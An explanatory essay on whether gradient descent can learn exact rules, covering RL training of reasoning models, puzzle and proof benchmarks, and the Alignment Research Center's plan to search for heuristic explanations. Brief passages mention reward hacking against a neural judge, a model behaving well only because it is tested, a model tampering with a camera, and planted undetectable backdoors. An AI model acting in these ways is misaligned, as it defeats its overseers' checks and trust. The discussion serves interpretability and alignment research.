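*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a problem contributes no gradient if none of the model's sampled answers is correct. This holds under all four training methods it considers, including the one it proposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all.

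More elaborate methods do not necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four such methods earned no reward on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. Two of the four estimate the value of an intermediate step by continuing from it several times and measuring how often the attempts succeed, which gives no information when every attempt fails. Training these two for about five times as long made no difference. In another setting, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods learned the task.

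A model that sometimes succeeds may still fail to learn the rule, because its successes may come from luck. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied a task with two separate chains of points, in which the model must go from a given point to the end of the same chain. A model that wanders between the chains reaches the right end about half the time. But if every training example starts far from the end, the reward hardly depends on whether any single step was good. They proved that the behaviour of their simplified transformer then stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. Parity poses a similar difficulty, since guessing is right half the time but gives almost no information about the rule.

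Easier examples solve the problem, since a good step close to the end has a clear effect on the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on systems of equations with 15 levels of difficulty. After training on the hardest level alone, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level, compared with 96.2% after training on an even mixture of all 15 levels. A mixture of only the first ten levels still gave 91.6% on the hardest, but training only on very easy problems failed.

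### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. It then applied reinforcement learning, without first training the model on worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

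For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each solution a weight. This is the solution's reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A positive weight makes a solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the weights are:

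| Correct solutions out of 16 | Weight of each correct solution | Weight of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large weight, while a group of answers that are all wrong or all right has no effect. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for formatting its reasoning and answer as required, limited how far each update could change the model's probabilities, and added a small penalty for drifting from a recent version of the model.

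Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised this to 86.7%. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses contribute little.

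The solutions also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either behavior. However, accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length, so part of the improvement came from the higher limit.

The model could already solve some competition problems before reinforcement learning began, as its initial score of 15.6% shows. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

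### New reasoning or better selection?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason or only makes it choose its best existing reasoning more often. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds new reasoning, the trained model should still solve more problems than its base model however many attempts both get.

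The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but on every benchmark in the study the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

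A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful and also lost it a problem that it could solve before.

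Few of the base models' late successes were lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had written at least one valid chain of reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

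Training on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did extend what a model could solve. The trained model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Worked solutions from outside can therefore supply steps that the model's own attempts don't contain, as they did in the parity experiments.

Selection alone can take a model from almost never following a rigid rule to always following it. The parity model of Tsilivis and colleagues writes out its steps a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise. If training keeps only the correct outputs and copies their proportions, full solutions make up 40% of the next round, then 57%, then 73%, with their odds doubling each time. After nine rounds, even a share that starts at 1 in 1,000 exceeds one third, the threshold for writing out the steps by default.

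Their trained transformers behaved in much the same way. On 50-bit parity, accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million examples of ordinary text prediction, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% very quickly. Here reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write out the steps but added no knowledge of XOR. If it began before the model had learned the steps well enough, the model wrote longer answers but did not always become accurate.

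### When the base model never succeeds

Two replies to Yue and colleagues argue that their result reflects particular training runs, not a limit of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the first, from a project called ProRL. ProRL's researchers argue that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the models had explored enough. They trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported gains on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

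The second reply is a more controlled experiment. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built programming tasks from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the tasks, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test problems), which suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

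Training with the usual all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding each program according to the share of test cases it passed. This rewarded gradual improvement, but the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model stayed at that level for about 450 more steps and then abruptly learned to solve almost the whole family of problems. They compare the jump to grokking.

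The partial credit worked by rewarding programs that came closer to the exact one, but it was not always enough. On a harder family, the model passed a few more test cases and then stopped improving, without ever writing a correct program. Training on an easier family first helped only if that family was related to the target. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for puzzles about finding a sequence, but equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

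They also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, 60–70% of its programs were fully correct on several combinations of features that it had trained on only separately, up from almost none. It still scored close to zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly.

Another approach is to learn from the failed attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes a method that ranks the wrong attempts in a group and weights them differently, so that a group with no success still produces a gradient. Whether that gradient leads to a solution depends on whether the ranking picks out attempts that were on the right track.

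The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution, and the practical question is how many attempts it would need. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It then produces the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model produces the whole solution in 37% of attempts. Training has then given the model an ability it effectively lacked, even though it could already do each step.

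The number of samples also affects which problems look impossible. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem the base model fails eight times may still be well within its reach. At a success rate of 5%, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, while 256 attempts almost always include a success.

Better selection is the better supported explanation for most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters and used public training methods from 2025. Sun and colleagues' result shows that reinforcement learning is not always limited to improving selection. According to the survey, many researchers now expect the outcome to depend on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. The leading companies' much larger training runs are mostly unpublished, so we can't tell from either study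 how their models learned.

### Changed numbers and long puzzles

While this training spread, two sets of experiments by researchers at Apple persuaded many people that language models did not follow exact rules. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The method for solving a problem doesn't depend on the numbers, so a model that follows it should do equally well on every version. The models' accuracy varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed.

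Accuracy fell much further when the problems included a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This looks like a shortcut of using every number given, since almost every number in an ordinary school problem is needed.

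The drop in accuracy when only the numbers change is weaker evidence, because larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and a model could follow the right method and still make more calculation errors. The tests also covered models from 2024, few of which had been trained at scale on problems with checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about later models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without a long chain of thought, using four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder by adding pieces. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest.

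The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks, but n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time.

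*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that such scores confuse the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Solutions could exceed the amount of text a model was able to write, and some models stopped early for this reason. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi repeats one simple procedure. Some river-crossing puzzles, those with a three-person boat and six or more pairs of travellers, had no solution, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. The comment's human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check these points independently.

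The criticisms do not explain everything. One of the reasoning models failed on river crossings that need only 11 moves, which fit easily in an answer. Models also did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the full procedure. This second result is hard for the critics to explain, but it also gives little support to the objection about gradient descent. A model that fails when given the rule has trouble carrying it out reliably, which does not show whether training could have found the rule.

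Models have since become more reliable, at least on simpler steps. GPT-5 kept a running total for 2,100 steps, about twice as many as the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, although adding a number is easier than keeping track of three pegs.

### Inferring an exact rule from examples

The rules of tests such as the Tower of Hanoi appear many times in the training text. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to test rules that a model has not seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

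OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on this benchmark in May 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in the company's own table of September 2026. A company's own figures call for some caution. The released version of o3, for example, did worse on an ARC-AGI test than an earlier preview had, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. But such differences are too small to explain a rise from 3% to 95%, and that rise rules out the claim that networks trained by gradient descent cannot infer exact rules from a few examples.

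During such a test, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, so gradient descent does not find the rule of the particular task. The model can write down a possible rule, try it on the examples, and try another if it doesn't fit. Training had to produce a model that proposes good candidates and recognises bad ones. The model then searches for the exact rule in written symbols, where it can drop a wrong candidate entirely and try a very different one.

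Banburski made his remark about gradient descent and solid rules in a talk about the first version of this benchmark. He was right about the networks of the time, which could apply a rule only if their parameters encoded it.

### Machine-checked mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. The Decoder reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a code interpreter or other tools, and that three former medallists graded them. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model that drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning.

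Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes how some other entrants wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against rigid rules. A proof has to follow these rules exactly. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", for instance, one has to supply the proof of B first and the proof of A second, and the check fails if they are in the wrong order.

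Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company published Lean proofs solving ten open problems, produced by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no such gaps.

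A complete proof can still be less original than it seems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A person has to judge whether the formal statement means what the authors claim and whether anyone had proved it before.

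OpenAI published a much larger collection on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, though a family need not correspond to a single problem. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

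Many of the proofs exist in Lean, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs, and that the group wants companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

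### An exact proof from an inexact model

The Lean proofs are strong evidence that systems trained by gradient descent can produce long, exact arguments. They are much weaker evidence that the models' parameters contain exact rules of logic, because the checker would accept the same file from a person, a network or a random generator.

Repeated attempts can make up for an unreliable model. If a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 99.3% chance of writing at least one in 5,000 independent attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. Someone who sees only the accepted proof can't tell how many attempts failed. Much of the same process can happen within a single long answer, since a model can abandon several approaches before it settles on one.

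But sampling and checking alone cannot find long proofs. If a proof has 50 steps and each could go in ten directions, there are 10⁵⁰ possible routes, far too many to try. A model that picks the right direction half the time would still need about a million billion attempts. At 90% per step, it would need about 200. A model that finds such proofs must therefore have learned a great deal about which steps are promising, even if it has learned no rule perfectly.

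This changes what gradient descent has to find. In single-pass parity, the parameters have to implement the whole rule, and versions that fall slightly short are useless. A model that proposes steps for a checker can be slightly worse and still succeed with more attempts, so training can improve it gradually. Exactness comes from the symbols the model writes in and the checker that rejects errors. To find out whether the model also holds an exact rule internally, researchers would have to trace its computation or test it on problems from a different distribution, as they did with smaller networks.

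The arrangement also depends on a check that the model cannot exploit. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward reasoning because it had found that when a neural network was the judge, the model could learn to get high scores without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. For work such as writing, which has no reliable check, DeepSeek used worked examples from people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

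## Searching for explanations of networks by gradient descent, from 2022

Researchers worked out largely by hand how a small network adds modulo 113. Doing the same for a model with billions of parameters would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center wants to automate this work by using gradient descent to search for explanations, just as developers already use it to search for networks. Patel's doubts in the interview with Christiano were about this kind of search.

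### A best guess that can be revised

The center is looking for heuristic explanations, which describe structure in a calculation. They support a best guess about some quantity, made by treating everything else as random or unrelated.

Wu illustrates this by estimating how many completed Sudoku grids exist. The 27 constraints are that each row, column and 3×3 box must contain all nine digits. Treating the 81 cells as random and the constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, which must be wrong because valid grids exist. Starting from grids whose boxes are all correct raises the estimate to about 15,000.

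The estimate improves again if we account for constraints that follow from others. If all the boxes are correct, and so are two of the three rows that run through the same boxes, the third row must be correct too. The same holds for columns, so six constraints are redundant. Leaving them out gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ grids, much closer to the true number of about 7 × 10²¹. For a neural network, the quantity might be its accuracy, and we would estimate it from the network's weights instead of from test results.

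The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that the center does not ask for proofs because a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even if most of those interactions don't matter. Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers, but their shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A heuristic version of a similar analysis, which approximated the leftover errors instead of bounding them, came much closer to the true accuracy.

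### A search that runs alongside training

In 2022, Christiano set out the case for an efficient search for explanations in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He started from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. An explanation of why GPT-3 tends to use "happy" and "smile" together could then have up to 175 billion parameters. Nobody could read it, but a computer could still search for it and use it.

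There are about a million possible 20-bit models and about a million possible 20-bit explanations, so a search that tries every candidate takes no longer to find the explanation than to find the model. This assumes that a computer can score an explanation about as quickly as a model, which requires a formal definition of a good explanation.

Nobody could find a large network this way, so Christiano applies the same argument to each step of local search. Suppose each training step tries random changes to the model until one lowers the loss. If a typical successful change takes 10 bits to describe, each step needs about 1,000 tries. If the explanation was good before the step and the repair it now needs also takes 10 bits to describe, finding the repair takes about 1,000 tries too. Christiano offers no such calculation for gradient descent, which changes every parameter at once, but he considers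 it very plausible that an argument that works for local search would extend to it.

He also gives a counterexample to the starting assumption. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down. On a large random grid, two patterns might appear together unusually often because of a moving shape that takes 250 cells to describe. The explanation has to include that shape, so it is larger than the model. Christiano calls the shape a glider, although the familiar glider fits in a 3×3 square.

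The glider is also a good example of rigidity. It has five live cells, and removing any one leaves a shape that dies out or settles in place. If a search built a glider cell by cell, there would be no signal that it was close.

Christiano proposes looking for gliders where they occur. They can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise by chance on a random grid. If one appears in every million cells, for example, simulating a few million cells will almost certainly produce one. The search therefore takes no more computation than running the model. But this approach abandons gradient descent for such cases, as Christiano acknowledges, and replaces it with a search through what the model produces. He conjectures that finding an explanation takes at most as much computation as finding the model and running it.

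### Telling two mechanisms apart

An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish different causes of the same behaviour. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may be predicting how light will reflect off a person, or it may be predicting that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano wants an explanation of the normal case that does not also cover tampering.

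He compared the conjecture that we can efficiently find such explanations with the conjecture that we can efficiently find a test that separates the two cases. If no efficient test exists, nobody could train a detector for tampering, even with perfect labels for every situation. He therefore wanted to settle the conjecture about tests first, and expected that an argument for it would probably extend to explanations.

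Christiano uses tests for prime numbers as one of his trial cases. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. But 561 also passes this test, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. When 2⁵⁶⁰ is computed in the usual way, by repeated squaring, the remainder goes from 67 to 1, since 67² is 8 × 561 + 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so the 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Understanding why primes pass led mathematicians to this way of distinguishing the two mechanisms for passing the test. Christiano wanted to know whether an automatic procedure could find it too.

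### When the explanation is as rigid as the rule

Explaining a simple behaviour may mostly require finding one feature direction. Christiano imagines a neuron that is active when a person is in front of the camera and that causes the model to predict a face. Finding this neuron would nearly explain the prediction. He does not expect real models to be so simple, but he argues that the task is similar if the information lies along a direction or in a more complicated function of the activations.

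Explaining a model that reasons seems to require much more, because an explanation of its correct answers has to match, step by step, the argument that leads to them. Such an explanation can be as rigid as the rule the model follows. For example, a network could compute the parity of 30 bits with a chain of 29 XOR gates. If an explanation describes 28 of the gates correctly but leaves out one, the estimate treats that gate's output as random. The estimated accuracy is then 50%, the same as the accuracy of a version of parity that ignores one bit.

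Christiano's reply to Patel applies here too, since gradient descent has already found this structure. If training reached the parity network, it must have passed through a series of networks with gradually lower loss, and the explanation could change along with them. An explainer also has an advantage over the learner, because it can inspect the output of every gate. Scoring the explanation on each gate separately would give credit for getting 28 of the 29 right. Intermediate steps helped networks learn parity for the same reason.

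The algorithm inside a network can also be less rigid than the rule it computes, as in the network that learned modular addition. An explanation that covered four of that network's five frequencies should already predict an accuracy well above chance. The circuit also formed gradually, so an explainer that followed the weights during training would have had time to adjust.

However, a model can use a mechanism without representing why it works or how often it fails, and an explanation has to account for both. When a reader asked about chess programs in a discussion of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano answered that gradient descent would learn the explanations of neural networks, but a hand-coded chess program would need a partly hand-coded explanation. He conjectures that writing this explanation would not be much harder than designing the program.

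Christiano's view is that whatever search produced a mechanism should also be able to produce its explanation, with similar effort. This is narrower than claiming that gradient descent can find any explanation. His view could therefore hold even if gradient descent can't reach rigid structure that a person designed.

### A score for half an explanation

Gradient descent needs a score that improves before the explanation is complete. The center proposed one called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability one quarter carries two. An explanation's total is the number of bits needed to point out structure, plus the surprise that remains after accounting for that structure. A lower total is better.

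The example in the Alignment Research Center's post is a circuit with eight inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs 1 for all 256 possible inputs. This surprising result occurs because the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The NOT gates on the inputs differ between the halves, but the later NOT gates match.

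With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. It takes one bit to specify that the final gate is an OR, which makes an output of 1 more likely and reduces the total to 107.25 bits. The post then adds the pattern of the NOT gates, which takes 15 more bits but lowers the total only to 107.17. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates completes the explanation and lowers the total to 23.

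In that order, the score gives almost no reward for a large and correct part of the explanation. The same method of scoring gives a better route if one works backwards from the output:

| What the explanation has pointed out so far | Bits used | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The pair of gates feeding it are opposites | 3 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
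| So are the next two pairs | 7 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| So are the four pairs nearest the inputs | 15 | 51.1 | 66.1 |
| The NOT gates on the inputs differ | 23 | 0 | 23 |

(Each pair of gates costs two bits, one for the gates being opposites and one for the NOT gates after them matching.)

A partial explanation can thus improve the score even when the finished explanation is exact, but the improvement depends on the order in which the pieces are added and on the type of gate. AND and OR gates give outputs that lean towards 0 or 1, so knowing the last few gates already helps predict the result. In a circuit made of XOR gates, the outputs stay balanced, and the score on the final output would improve only with the last piece.

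The center proposes turning choices such as "same" or "opposite" into adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to minimise the total surprise while the network trains. This is a form of relaxation, so it may run into the flat regions and partly right answers that stopped Gaunt and colleagues' programs.

### What an explanation should leave out

David Matolcsi, who worked on the center's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, published a detailed critique after he left. He doubted that anyone could define a score that would direct effort to the right things.

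One of Matolcsi's examples is GPT-2, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American politics and nothing inside the network explains them, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training text, which he calls an empirical regularity. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation cannot show whether the model is behaving well only because it is being tested. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept without explaining them.

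A search could also find explanations that go beyond what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would look better by most measures, so the search might use its compute to rediscover physics that the model has not learned. It could then need far more compute than training did. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing the search "capacity allocation", and he thought that explaining anything interesting would require solving it.

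He also raised difficulties about explaining models that act in the world. A model's success may depend on a Python interpreter or on people, so an explanation of that success has to include them. We often explain what people do by their goals. For example, we expect a shop to have food because its staff want to stock the shelves. But "the model wants the camera to show a diamond" explains guarding the diamond and tampering with the camera equally well.

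Matolcsi also questioned whether every surprising fact has a reasonably short heuristic explanation. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, is that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the center's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

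### Advice and a computing budget

Christiano replied to the critique in 2026, after returning to lead the center. He said its researchers no longer treat logical facts as brute facts. In a system that only computes, such as two chess programs playing each other, they now aim to explain everything, including how the value of a queen follows from the rules and the programs. They accept brute facts only about data from outside the system, and the search should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

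The new plan uses estimators written G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the amount of computation allowed, and π is advice that describes structure. The advice can be empty for a network with random weights. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

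An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows the roles of π and m. A circuit reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. The advice states that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, which has no deeper reason. The estimator uses its budget to find that number by checking the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only some of them, it treats the rest as evenly split between 0 and 1.

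Christiano addresses the problem of capacity allocation with this division. The search no longer has to decide which details to explain, because π covers all the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator works through accidental details as far as its budget allows. He acknowledges that this makes the plan more ambitious. It also moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, where the center must show that it can explain a trained network in a purely computational setting.

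The standard for success is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that estimators of this kind can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. With 10,000 samples, the typical error in estimating an accuracy near 50% is half a percentage point. Given suitable advice, the estimator should do at least as well in the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times.

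This would be useful, for example, for estimating the probability of rare failures. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, seeing it even once would take around 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it must work from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs out of a million, and the default guess for the rest is 0. A mechanistic estimator without advice would estimate the average output as 0.0001, while sampling would give 1. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

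Two conditions keep the advice from being trivial. It may be at most a constant factor larger than the network, and it must work for a question chosen at random afterwards, so it cannot simply contain the answer. The version of the principle that matters for the objection adds a time limit. For every training method, there should be a method of finding the advice that takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two take equally long, training and explaining a model would take twice as long as training it alone.

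### Why the search has to watch training

The time limit would be easier to meet if the search could start from a finished network, but cryptography suggests that this can fail. Wu discusses the problem using circuits made of reversible gates, whose inputs one can always recover from their outputs. In such a circuit with 15 wires, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit is random, the chance that none of them produces an output ending in five zeros is less than 1 in 100 trillion. If someone finds a circuit with this property, there is presumably a reason, such as a set of gates that handles those inputs separately.

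Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation can hide such reasons. This technique rewrites a program so that its behavior stays exactly the same, but nobody can efficiently work out from the new code how the old code worked. A designer could build the circuit in a few minutes, obfuscate it and publish the result. The property would still have an explanation, but nobody could find it efficiently. In some settings, researchers can also plant undetectable backdoors that make a trained network misbehave when the input contains a secret signal.

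Wu therefore rejects the hope that every fact we can find efficiently has an explanation we can find efficiently. He keeps a weaker hope that we can find the explanation efficiently if we have a complete record of training. A person who sees only the number 8,051 has to search for its factors, but one who watched someone multiply 83 by 97 already knows them. Likewise, an explainer that follows each training step might detect the secret signal entering the network. Wu suggests that gradient descent may be unable to create a whole backdoor in a single step, because each step follows only the immediate improvement.

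Wu asks that the explanation account only for the structure the model relies on, since the worst failures involve a model using something that people do not know. Parts of the network that training never meaningfully changed can still be treated as random by default.

Obfuscation is the clearest reason to think that explaining a mechanism can be much harder than producing it. It is a worst case, and there is no evidence that ordinary gradient descent obfuscates networks in this sense. Christiano's plan needs the training record regardless, and that record may be incomplete. Matolcsi points out that a company may develop a new product by further training an old base model. The center might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

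### Networks with nothing to explain

The center's best results so far are for networks with random weights. Its estimators for these networks use a method called cumulant propagation, which starts from known statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn.

For example, suppose a single unit's input follows the standard bell curve, and the unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives an average output of 0.3989, while an estimate from 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.006. In a network with several layers, the calculation becomes approximate. Tracking correlations among larger groups of units makes it more accurate but slower.

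The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls this estimator one of the center's crown jewels. On average over random weights, it estimates the mean output of a standard multilayer network more efficiently than sampling does. The center had earlier outperformed sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the share of directions that satisfy a set of random linear constraints.

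The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tested whether gradient descent can use such estimates. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network without attention.) The researchers trained one network to imitate another by lowering an estimate, calculated from the weights, of the difference between them. Training worked, though no better than the ordinary method. This is direct evidence that gradient descent can follow the slope of such an estimate.

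But these networks need no advice, because π is empty when the weights are random. The results support the part of the plan that turns an explanation into an estimate, but provide little evidence about whether gradient descent can find an explanation. The closest work on that question covers two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2025, the center believed it could learn the necessary advice in parallel with training, but it had not yet found an efficient way to turn that advice into an estimate in all the cases it studied.

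Tests on language models gave mixed results. Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often small transformers produce specific words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that extrapolated from the networks' internal activations did much better than plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the rare word did better still. The activation methods were also only partly mechanistic, because they fitted their statistics to random samples.

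### The smallest networks that resist explanation

AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, is the sharpest available test of whether explaining is harder than finding. Most of the center's work on it concerns recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes three of them:

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of a hand-built network | Explanation of the trained network |
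|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Complete |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

The hand-built network for two numbers calculates their difference. If the list is 3 and 5, it scores the first position at 5 − 3 = 2 and the second at −2, so it correctly picks the 3. The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly off, so it makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000, when the two numbers are almost equal. The researchers derived this error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of test lists.

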